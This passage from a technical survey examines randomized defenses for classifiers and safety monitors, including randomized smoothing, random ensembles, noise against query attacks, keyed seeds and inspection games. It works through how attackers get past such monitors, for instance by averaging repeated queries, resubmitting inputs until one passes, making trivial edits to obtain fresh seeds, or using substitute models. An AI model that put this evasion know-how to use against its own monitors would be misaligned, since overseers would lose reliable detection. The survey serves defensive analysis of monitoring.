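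The trick also works on whole images. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a rigged classifier had 100 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, even though every one of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could use a similar trick to pass a safety inspection if it knew the test images in advance.

Voráček and Hein's repair rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level, which removes the traces, and draws the rounded values directly using exact probabilities. With one set of noise reused for all images, the repair increased the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. For ordinary networks, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points in their main comparison, so the published figures are probably not far off. For the rigged single-pixel classifier, the certified radius fell to 0.6, below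 the true distance of 0.82.

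## Choosing the classifier at random

In randomized smoothing, the random draws only estimate a fixed average. Game theory offers a stronger argument for randomness, in which unpredictability itself protects the defender. The defender and the attacker play a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender sets the probability of running each of several classifiers, a design researchers call a mixture or a randomized ensemble. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn.

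### Two classifiers and a coin

Suppose classifiers A and B both flag a certain harmful input, and the attacker can change it in either of two ways.

| | A runs | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| First change | Passes | Flagged |
| Second change | Flagged | Passes |

The first change always passes if the operator only runs A, and the second always passes if the operator only runs B. If the operator runs A with probability p and B otherwise, the first change passes with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The attacker picks the change more likely to pass, so the worst-case pass probability is the larger of p and 1 − p. This is lowest, at one half, when the operator chooses between A and B with a fair coin.

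Now suppose a third change gets past both classifiers. The attacker uses that one and always succeeds, whatever p is.

Random choice can also lower the attacker's success rate only so far. If the operator has M classifiers and the attacker can fool each of them somehow, at least one classifier runs with probability 1/M or more. The attacker can target that one, so each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/M. An attacker who can retry without penalty will soon succeed, even if that probability is low. The success rate stays at 1/M only if the operator picks each classifier with equal probability and no single change fools two classifiers at once.

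In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved the corresponding limit for a whole set of inputs. Let e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ e_M be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier. The mixture's adversarial risk is at least the smallest of e₁, e₂/2, …, e_M/M. If an attacker can fool each of five classifiers on 58 percent of inputs, mixing them could in principle bring the risk down to 11.6 percent.

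### The case for mixing

The best-known proof in favor of choosing classifiers at random comes from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. Its attacker incurs a penalty λ for each input changed, which represents limited computing power or the wish to avoid detection, so it changes only the inputs that can cross the classifier's boundary. The defender's best reply is to reverse the classification in the strip where those inputs land, but this creates a new weakness at the edge of the strip, and the attacker moves there. With deterministic strategies, the two sides never reach an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side wants to change.

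Suppose we find the best attack on any given deterministic classifier, then train a second classifier to do as well as possible against that attack. A mixture that usually runs the first classifier and occasionally runs the second has a strictly lower worst-case risk than the first alone, once the attacker's effort is counted in the defender's favor.

The experiment used the same method. The first classifier learned from attack images in the usual way, and the second learned from attack images built against the first. The mixture used the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, it had a robust accuracy of 0.55 and a clean accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.42 and 0.83 for a single classifier. The attack, adaptive PGD, works like PGD with EOT, but it computes the average exactly instead of sampling it, since there are only two classifiers.

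The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomize and removed the penalty. They proved that the order of play then doesn't matter. The lowest risk a randomizing defender can guarantee equals the highest risk an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist, and exact ones exist whenever the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers. They also showed that randomizing doesn't help an attacker who already knows the defender's mixture of classifiers. Their experimental gain on CIFAR-10 was only slightly more than 1 percent, and a mixture of two networks took about four times as long to train as a single network.

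### Why attacks on the average loss fail

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) overturned the figure of 0.55 by showing that adaptive PGD can miss attacks on a mixture even when its gradients are exact.

For example, suppose moving an input 0.9 to the right fools classifier A, moving it up by 0.9 fools classifier B, and the attacker can move it a distance of at most 1. Moving the full distance right or up fools one classifier, so the input passes with probability one half. PGD adds the two gradients and moves diagonally, about 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither. If each classifier's raw score is the distance to its boundary, the average loss is 0.60 for the diagonal move and 0.54 for moving straight right or up. No allowed move has a higher average loss than the diagonal one, so more steps won't help. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests,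 ten random restarts made adaptive PGD slightly weaker.

Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. It changes the input just enough to fool that classifier, and keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They used it on mixtures built by the 2020 recipe, where the first member is the single classifier in the table. The perturbation limit was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

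| Images and network | Single classifier, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the mixture is less robust than its first network alone. The second network has no robustness, and these mixtures ran the first about 90 percent of the time. If every image that can fool the first network had a version that fooled both, the first row's mixture would score 0.9 × 45.66, or 41.1 percent. ARC measured 40.7 percent, so nearly every image that can fool the first network has a version that fools both.

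Simple arithmetic also casts doubt on the original 0.55. An attacker can target the first classifier whenever it can be fooled and the second otherwise, which limits accuracy to 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 0.45.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks from a method that trains them to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87 percent of the attack images built for the other two, and none of those built for itself. If the weaknesses had been separate, an even mixture would have kept about two thirds of its accuracy. The mixture's accuracy was 43.36 percent under adaptive PGD and 14.88 percent under ARC. Some images fooled several networks, but attacks aimed at one network weren't designed to find them. Similarly, Liu and Wei's finding that attack images built for one seed mostly fail under another doesn't rule out images that work under several seeds.

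Even the ARC figures may be too high. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) found that every existing attack lacked at least one of two desirable properties, and proposed a new attack.

### When a random choice pays

For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when mixing helps. Let d be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier but has no single change that fools both. Mixing helps only if

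d > |e₁ − e₂|

and in that case a fair coin is best, with a risk of

½ (e₁ + e₂ − d)

Let d be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but not both with the same change to the input. Choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin lowers the attacker's success rate only if d is larger than the gap between the rates at which the attacker can fool each one. Otherwise the operator should always run the better classifier. Suppose the attacker can fool one classifier on 50 percent of inputs and the other on 60 percent, and d is 20 percent. The attacker then succeeds 45 percent of the time against the coin, compared with 50 percent against the better classifier alone. An uneven split such as 80 to 20 never does better than both of these options.

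This explains why the 2020 recipe failed. The attacker can fool its second classifier on every input, so e₂ is 100 percent. In the first row of the table, e₁ is about 54 percent, so d would have to exceed 46 percent for the recipe to work. That means that for about 84 percent of the inputs on which the attacker can fool the first classifier, no single change could fool both.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a better training method, BARRE, which trains each new member on attacks against the whole mixture, including that member. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five small networks kept 47.35 percent accuracy under ARC, while a single small network kept 41.99 percent. A mixture of four larger networks kept 52.13 percent, while a single larger network kept 48.72 percent. Much of the small networks' gain does not depend on BARRE, since a mixture of five that differed only in their random starting weights,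 each trained separately on attack images, scored 45.77 percent.

So mixing helps, but much less than the theory allows. Five members as robust as the single small network could reach 88 percent accuracy if no input fooled more than one of them. But networks that learn the same task from the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

### A fixed rule that does as well

An operator who owns both classifiers in the first example can run both and flag whatever either one flags. This stops both changes, whereas choosing a classifier by coin toss lets half the attacks through. It also requires a second run and may cause more false alarms.

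Choosing between the two classifiers by coin flip gives error rates halfway between those of two fixed rules, "flag if either flags" and "flag only if both flag". This holds for both missed attacks and false alarms, so at least one of the fixed rules makes no more errors in total than the coin flip.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved this for every randomized classifier with two verdicts. Let h(x) be the probability of flagging x, and let the fixed rule with threshold α flag x whenever h(x) is above α. Then

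risk of the randomized classifier ≥ average risk of the fixed rules, over all α from 0 to 1

so some fixed rule is at least as robust. For a mixture, the fixed rule is a weighted vote. For noise added to the input, it is a smoothed classifier, with a threshold that may differ from the usual one half.

The theorem applies even to the example that Meunier and colleagues use to motivate randomness. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to the negative class, a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, both positive, and the attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −½ positive, and the other labels everything above ½ positive. Under attack, each classifier errs on every input, while choosing between them with a fair coin errs on three quarters of inputs on average. A rule that labels an input positive if either classifier does also errs on every input. A rule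 that requires both classifiers to label it positive errs on only half, because it never labels anything positive. The average of these two rules' error rates is three quarters, as the theorem requires. The second rule has the lowest adversarial risk but ignores its input, so a lower adversarial risk doesn't always make a better monitor.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe families of classifiers where mixing cannot help. One consists of classifiers with parallel boundaries, which differ only in how strict they are. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that picks its threshold at random. An input that passes at the strictest threshold passes at all the others, so mixing in looser thresholds catches nothing more.

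The fixed vote takes more computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared their four-network mixture with a deterministic ensemble of four networks of the same size. The mixture's robust accuracy was 52.13 percent and the ensemble's was 52.15 percent, but the mixture needed a quarter of the computation per image. For a monitor that reads a lot of traffic, that saving may be the best reason to choose a classifier at random. An operator with a strict cap on false alarms may have another reason, since the "either" rule may flag too much and the "both" rule too little.

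With three or more classes, a randomized classifier can be strictly better than every deterministic one. Suppose inputs come equally from three classes, and the attacker can turn inputs from any two classes into the same ambiguous input. A deterministic classifier must give each ambiguous input one label, so it can fully protect only one class, and the attacker wins two times in three. If the classifier instead flips a coin between the two possible labels, the attacker wins only half the time. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several cases with a significant gain and identifies three structural conditions that any such case must meet. These gains don't apply to a monitor that only passes or flags inputs, because it has only two classes.

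The two-verdict theorem also assumes that attacking carries no penalty. This probably explains why it doesn't conflict with the 2020 proof, in which the attacker incurs one. If the penalty is 0.6 and a successful attack is worth 1, a change that always passes is worth making, but one that passes half the time is not. Randomness can then deter an attack that it could not reliably stop. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a favorable decision. Under certain conditions, an even mixture of two classifiers does better against them than any deterministic classifier. The gain is largest when people have the resources to game either classifier but not both, and when both classifiers are accurate on honest data.

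### Fixing the draws in advance

Fixing the seeds is another way to make a randomized monitor deterministic. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, draw t seeds before any attacker appears and take a majority vote over those same t runs for every input. Their theorem requires

t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of inputs the attacker can choose from for each original, δ is a small allowance for bad luck, and η is a safety margin. The vote then protects nearly every original whose worst-case pass probability was below ½ − η.

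The logarithm comes from a counting argument. If an attacked input passes on at most 40 percent of draws, the chance that it passes on most of t independent draws shrinks exponentially as t grows. The sum of these chances over all |A| inputs is small once t is large compared with log |A|. Almost any set of t seeds therefore works against all the attacker's options at once, so the operator could publish the seeds.

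The required number of seeds can still be very large. Within the 8/255 limit, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so |A| has almost 3,800 digits. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million seeds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, reduces this to a little over 400,000. The true requirement is probably much lower, since neighboring images mostly get the same verdict and don't need separate protection.

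The margin also weakens the guarantee. If attacks on the randomized monitor succeed 10 percent of the time on average, the guarantee for the vote with η at 0.1 can be as weak as a 25 percent success rate, plus δ. A majority vote gives no guarantee if the randomized monitor's worst-case pass probability is one half, as in the two-classifier example.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on a defense that fills three quarters of a network's first layer with random filters and redraws them for every input. For comparison, they trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and combined their votes. On CIFAR-10, the fixed networks had 63.02 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.49 percent for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defense. Their clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 86.03 compared with 85.80 percent. The fixed networks were trained with the same filters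 they later used, an advantage the theorem doesn't cover. The attacks may also have been weak. AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD, but here it reduced accuracy less for both versions, so their true robust accuracy is probably lower than these figures.

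## Noisy answers against an attacker who can only query

A majority vote loses little robustness if it uses the same random draws for every input. Fresh draws matter more against a black-box attacker, who has to infer gradients from the classifier's answers. Several defenses for image classifiers add noise to make those answers less informative.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Many classifiers return a score for each class. The attacker usually tries to lower the margin f(x), which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier is wrong. To find out how the margin changes, the attacker moves the image a small distance μ in a random direction u and compares two answers:

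g = [ f(x + μu) − f(x) ] / μ · u

The average of g over many directions approximates the gradient. Other attacks use random search, which makes a random change and keeps it only if the margin falls. The best known, the Square attack, changes square patches of the image.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed a defense that adds fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to every query. The attacker's estimate becomes

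g = [ f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂) ] / μ · u

where v₁ and v₂ are two independent draws. Suppose the margin's true slope along u is 1 and μ is 0.01, so the true difference between the two answers is 0.01. If the noise gives each answer a standard deviation of 0.05, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the signal.

A white-box attacker doesn't have this problem, because a backward pass computes the slope under a single draw of the noise. In effect, v₁ and v₂ are the same, so noise that shifts both scores equally cancels out. It would also cancel for a black-box attacker if the operator fixed the seed. A backward pass also gives the slope for every pixel at once, while a pair of queries gives it for one direction.

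### The ratio of noise to step

In Qin and colleagues' analysis, the defense's strength depends on ν/μ, the ratio of the defense's noise to the attacker's step size. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², so raising the ratio from 1 to 10 raises the bound about 39 times. The attacker can lower the ratio by taking larger steps. When the noise and the step were both 0.01, the gradient-estimating attack NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger steps make the attacker's estimate of the slope less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1 to 22.8 percent.

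The attacker can also submit each image M times and average the answers, a gradient-free form of expectation over transformation (EOT). Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on this attack's error. One part of the bound shrinks as M grows, but another, proportional to ν⁴/μ², remains however large M is. They conclude that averaging helps the attacker only up to a limit, especially when the ratio is large.

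The theorem doesn't establish such a limit. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower bound on the attacker's difficulty, and that the analysis provides only upper bounds. As M grows, the averaged answers approach the true average margins at the two points, so the noise disappears from the estimate. The attacker then has an accurate slope of the average margin, which is what the attacker needs to lower anyway. The part of the bound that remains comes from approximations in the proof.

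In practice, the number of queries limits the attacker. Qin and colleagues tested NES on CIFAR-10 with noise 20 times the step, and allowed 10,000 queries for each answer averaged. The attack's failure rate fell from 48.4 percent with one answer to 36.1 percent with five and 34.2 percent with ten, while the average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 1,448 to 5,763. With the total fixed at 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30.1 to 12.1 percent. Under the same fixed total, NES did slightly worse on ImageNet with averaging, probably because it could take fewer steps.

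With the step and M tuned for each attack, noise of 0.02 stopped the Square attack on only 11.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 10.1 percent of ImageNet images. Noise worked better when added to a network already trained on attack images. On CIFAR-10, adding noise of 0.05 to such a network raised the Square attack's failure rate from 49.9 to 73.0 percent and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

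### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to a network's hidden layers instead. They analyze how often noise makes a random search keep a bad change or reject a good one. If the network is roughly linear near the image and both the noise and the attacker's changes follow a normal distribution, this happens with probability

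arctan(k) / π

where k is the typical effect of the noise on the difference between two answers, divided by the typical effect of the attacker's change. The search goes wrong 25 percent of the time when k is 1, and 47 percent when k is 10. It can't do worse than a coin toss, so adding more noise eventually stops helping. Averaging M answers divides k by √M, so 100 answers bring 47 percent back down to 25.

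Nguyen and colleagues found that noise in deeper layers tends to disturb the margin more for the same loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard network VGG19 kept 58.4 percent accuracy under 10,000 queries of the Square attack with noise in its hidden layers, and 27.1 percent with noise on its input. Clean accuracy was about 95 percent in both cases. When the attacker used the same 10,000 queries to average ten answers at a time, accuracy fell by more than half, to 23.1 percent with hidden-layer noise and 3.2 percent with input noise.

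### What averaging costs

The cost is easiest to calculate when each answer is just "pass" or "flag". To estimate a pass probability p to within e, with 95 percent confidence, an attacker needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

queries. For p near one half and e = 0.05, that is 0.9604/0.0025, or about 385. Near p = 0.95 it is only 73, but an error of 0.01 around one half takes about 9,600. An attacker who wants to know 1,000 pass probabilities to within 0.05 may therefore need 385,000 queries, while a deterministic monitor would answer the same questions with 1,000.

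This is a worst case, because a search doesn't need such precision at every step. Many small steps can average out the noise by themselves, as Gao and colleagues found for white-box attacks. Scores also carry more information than verdicts.

Noise therefore multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs, but the attacker can still find inputs that usually pass. At a tenth of a cent per query, needing 385,000 queries raises the cost of the search from $1 to $385, which would deter few serious attackers. If the operator allowed each account 200 queries a day, the same search would take more than five years on one account. Noise gives real protection only where the operator limits queries, charges enough for them, or watches for suspicious ones.

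### Random scaling of the scores

Noise on the input or the hidden layers sometimes changes the label, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) avoids this by multiplying all of the network's raw scores by one random positive number, which is redrawn for each query. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the reported probabilities change from query to query. If two classes have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, a multiplier of 0.5 changes the first to 55 percent, and a multiplier of 10 changes it to 98 percent.

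They attacked this defense on CIFAR-10 with a Square attack that averages repeated answers, and compared the defense with noise on the input and noise on the output scores. The table gives the attack's success rate, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Defense | 1 answer | 10 answers averaged | 25 answers averaged | 100 answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% (47) | 55.5% (5,164) | 62.5% (974) | 74.1% (2,195) |
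| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% (10) | 42.5% (362) | 75.7% (889) | 73.2% (2,041) |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 57.0% (59) | 74.2% (2,458) | 94.9% (1,266) | 84.9% (2,182) |
| Output noise | 56.5% (56) | 69.9% (2,380) | 87.2% (958) | 84.4% (1,997) |

The last two columns come from a separate test on fewer images, so comparisons with the other columns are rough. Random scaling did better than noise in every column, but an attacker who averages 25 or more answers beats it on most images. The wider range of multipliers looked much stronger when the attacker averaged ten answers, but no stronger at 100.

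Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but argue that the defense gives "genuine robustness" rather than only delaying attacks. Their evidence is that doubling the Square attack's budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised its success rate only from 54.3 to 56.4 percent. But Square didn't average its answers. An attack that averaged 100 answers succeeded on 74.1 percent of images, with about 2,200 queries per success, so Square's small gain mostly reflects a weak attack.

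There may also be a better attack than averaging. The same random number multiplies every raw score, so it cancels out when the attacker divides one difference between scores by another. With three or more classes, an attacker could use these ratios to compare images without repeating any query. This wouldn't work on a monitor with two verdicts, because two scores give only one difference.

### Distortion without randomness

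A distortion can mislead a search without being random. Fu and colleagues divide the range of the margin into intervals. Within each interval, the reported margin rises with the true one for some values and falls for others, so an attacker can't tell whether a lower reported margin is progress. They tested deterministic and random versions on ImageNet against four variants of the Square attack, with up to 2,500 queries. Across three networks, the deterministic version's lowest accuracy was between 60.9 and 81.4 percent, and the random version's was between 61.3 and 82.2 percent. With input noise of 0.02 instead, accuracy was between 53.1 and 73.0 percent.

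Randomness therefore added almost no protection in these tests, though none of the four attacks averaged repeated answers, a tactic that would hurt only the random version. Fu and colleagues consider the random version easier to bypass, since repeating a query reveals both of the values it chooses between. With the deterministic version, an attacker who knows the defense's two settings can calculate the true margin from one answer, because the rising and falling values lie in separate parts of each interval. The four attacks didn't use that knowledge.

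The defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* is also deterministic. It adjusts the scores so that the slope an attacker measures points away from the true one. The adjustment adds about 15 percent to the running time. The paper's adaptive tests gave each attack 1,000 queries per ImageNet photograph. One attack averaged ten answers, and the other reversed direction whenever it got stuck. The comparison included Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defense that bends the scores into a fixed wave.

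| Defense | Success when averaging | Success when reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Gradient confusion has the lowest worst-case attack success rate of the three, at 30.1 percent. But averaging is a poor test of a deterministic defense, because the attacker uses ten queries to get the same answer ten times. In the paper's main test of the same network, the ordinary Square attack succeeded against gradient confusion on 33.8 percent of images, more than either adaptive version. Gradient confusion's lead over random scaling is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

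The measured change in direction also looks too small to explain all the protection. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the slope the attacker saw was off by 25 to 28 degrees on average. For very small steps, an error of that size misleads a random search only about 15 percent of the time.

### Attacks that don't need the scores

Some attacks use only the final label. They start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. They often take thousands of queries, whereas the best score-based attacks on an undefended classifier take dozens. Random scaling, gradient confusion and Fu and colleagues' defense leave every label unchanged, so they give no protection against these attacks.

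Noise that changes labels does interfere with label-only attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a label-only attack called SignFlip left an undefended VGG19 with 6.4 percent accuracy, compared with 86.0 percent with input noise and 76.5 percent with noise in the hidden layers. But they found that another label-only attack, RayS, was more effective than the score-based attacks, even against defended networks.

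The SignFlip figures probably overstate the protection, because that attack expects consistent labels. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted a label-only attack to random answers. It estimates how noisy the labels are near the current image and calculates how many queries it needs to find a good direction there. If a share ε of labels flip at random, that number grows with

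1 / (1 − 2ε)²

so 10 percent of flips require about 1.6 times as many queries, and 40 percent require 25 times as many.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Flipping 5 percent of labels more than tripled the perturbation the original attack needed, but didn't increase the one the adapted attack needed. Taking the majority of three answers for every query nearly restored the original attack's performance, but used more than twice as many queries as the adapted attack. They also attacked several published defenses that randomize the input or the network, and found "almost no extra robustness" compared with the same classifiers without randomness.

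An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with ordinary gradients, and submit the resulting image to the real classifier. Noise in the real classifier's answers doesn't affect the search, which takes place on the substitute. A defense that changes only the scores can't stop the finished image either, because it leaves the label unchanged. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested these attacks. Qin and colleagues argue that a good substitute usually requires the original training data, which attackers rarely have. That may hold for a private classifier, but it is little reassurance to an operator who adds noise to a publicly available model.

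## Repeated attempts and the cost of being caught

An attacker who can only query a monitor can use the queries to study it or to repeat an attack. If the monitor makes a fresh random draw for every query, the attacker can resend the same harmful input until one draw lets it through. Randomness is therefore a weakness when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. When the consequences are serious, random checks can deter an attacker even though they miss most of what happens.

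### Sending the same input again

Let p be the probability that the monitor blocks a certain harmful input on one attempt. If the draws are independent, the monitor blocks it N times in a row with probability pᴺ, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability 1 − pᴺ. With p = 0.99 and N = 100, that is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

or about 63 percent.

| Chance of blocking one attempt | Passes within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
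|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the verdict on each attempt, not gradients, scores or a search. A small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts, as it does with a random choice among classifiers.

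A deterministic monitor gives the same answer each time it sees the same input. Suppose 1,000 different harmful inputs each have a 99 percent chance of being blocked. If the operator randomly decides once whether to block each input and keeps that decision, about 10 inputs pass, however often the attacker sends them. If the decision is redrawn on every try and the attacker sends each input 100 times, about 634 pass at least once. The deterministic monitor therefore lets fewer inputs through, but it does worse on the 10 it misses, because they pass every time, while a fresh draw would usually block them.

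Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on randomized smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the results into groups of n, and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. With n at 100, this gave 1,000 predictions per image, which they used to calculate the chance of an error on any one try. The deterministic version used the same noise every time, so it made one prediction per image. As the number of tries grew, the randomized version fell below the deterministic one at every n they tested, even at 100. The images were ordinary test images, so the experiment shows how repetition exposes a classifier's existing mistakes. An attacker who first pushes an image toward the boundary would gain more.

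Voting over many noisy copies of a monitor mostly prevents repeated attempts from succeeding when the input is far from the decision boundary. If single copies flag a harmful input 70 percent of the time and the monitor takes a majority vote of 101 copies, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 0.1 percent. If single copies flag it only 60 percent of the time, that chance is about 88 percent.

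### Deriving the seed from the input

An operator can keep the random draws and still defeat plain repetition by calculating the seed from the input and a secret key:

seed = F(key, input)

Here F is a pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic tool whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A repeated input gets the same seed and therefore the same verdict, as long as the operator also controls rounding noise. A new input gets an unrelated seed, so the attacker can't predict the noise the monitor will apply.

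Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, use a fixed seed in a similar way against a different threat, a rival who trains a copy of a classifier on its answers. Their defense distorts the probabilities that the classifier returns, normally without changing the top label. One variant allows the top label to change for a random share of inputs. They choose those inputs once, from a fixed seed, because if the choice changed with every query, an attacker could repeat the query and combine the answers to recover the undistorted ones. They argue this from the design and report no test of it.

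The drawback is that the classifier gets the same images wrong each time. On CIFAR-100, a standard image set with 100 classes, dropping the restriction for 10 percent of inputs lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points in one setting. Ullah and Khojasteh consider a fixed set of errors arguably preferable to inconsistent answers.

The case for keyed seeds is less clear for a safety monitor. An innocent message with an unlucky seed triggers a flag every time, so the sender can't fix it by trying again. An attacker who finds an input that passes can also reuse and share it. Suppose the pass probability is 1 percent and the attacker wants 1,000 successes. With fresh draws, that takes about 100,000 attempts. With keyed seeds, the attacker needs about 100 different inputs to find one that passes and can then send it 1,000 times. Keyed seeds can therefore be worse against an attacker who needs many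 successes, although they are better against one who needs only one.

Changing the key makes any bypass found under the old key useless, but it also gives every blocked input another chance to pass. If the operator changes the key daily, an attacker can submit the same input once a day and get 365 attempts in a year. With a 1 percent chance of passing on each attempt, the input has a 97 percent chance of passing at least once.

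Small edits are a more serious problem. An attacker who changes one pixel or adds a space gets a new seed, so 100 trivial variants again give a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. The operator can remove such differences before calculating the seed, but no clean-up catches every harmless rewording. Using one secret seed for all inputs handles small edits better, because nearly identical inputs get the same noise and mostly the same verdict. But it makes the monitor easier for an attacker to search using queries, because the noise largely cancels when the attacker compares two answers.

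If the key leaks, anyone who also has a copy of the monitor faces one fixed function and can search it in private. Lucas and colleagues left open how much knowing a fixed seed helps an attacker. The later fixed-seed tests showed that it helps a great deal against diffusion purification.

### When the first detection ends access

If the operator closes an account at the first flagged attempt and the attacker can't open another, the attacker with a 1 percent pass probability has a 1 percent chance of ever getting through, instead of 63 percent.

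An attacker who keeps going until the first detection gets on average

P / (1 − P)

harmful inputs through, where P is the pass probability. At 1 percent, that is about 0.01. At 95 percent, the best a team can do by inspecting a random 5 percent of records, an average of 19 harmful acts go through before the first detection. That may be acceptable if each act does a little damage, and it is useless if the first one is a catastrophe.

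Randomness helps in this setting because it stops an attacker from testing privately whether an input will pass. An attacker with a private copy of a deterministic monitor can search until some input passes, then submit only that input and run no risk. If the real monitor makes fresh, secret draws, private searching can't raise the chance of passing above V, the worst-case pass probability. With V at 0.3, even an attacker with the best input loses access on the first attempt 70% of the time. A secret key has the same effect the first time an input arrives.

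Repetition can also work for the defender. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the formula for an auditor who looks for a lasting fault in a company's controls by inspecting m of its n controls in each cycle and recognizing a fault with probability d. The chance of finding a given fault within c cycles is

1 − (1 − dm/n)ᶜ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of catching a fault as 32 percent for one audit and 68.6 percent for three, if each audit inspects 8 of 20 controls and has a 0.8 chance (d) of detecting the fault when it inspects the faulty control. The formula is the same as for an attacker's repeated attempts, except that the auditor now needs only one success and the fault has to escape every time.

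*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan checks on whether people still understand research that AI has produced. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1 percent would fail, reaching the same chance takes about 460. Random sampling finds common problems with few audits, but an attacker who acts rarely may stay hidden for a long time.

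### Inspection games

Whether someone attacks at all depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a longer series of events, such as seismic readings under a nuclear test ban. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present the problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), covers later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

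The basic condition for deterrence is short. Let a be the share of cases the operator inspects and d the chance that an inspection recognizes a violation. A violation that goes undetected brings a gain G, a detected one brings a loss L, and honest behavior brings zero. The expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − ad)G − adL

and this is negative when

ad > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state deciding whether to break a treaty. Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 9 and d is 0.8. Then ad has to exceed 0.1, so the operator has to inspect more than 12.5 percent of cases. Just above that rate, about 90 percent of violations would still go undetected, but someone who weighs the odds would expect to lose more than they gain by trying.

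| Loss if detected (gain = 1, d = 0.8) | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1.25% |
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 31.25% |
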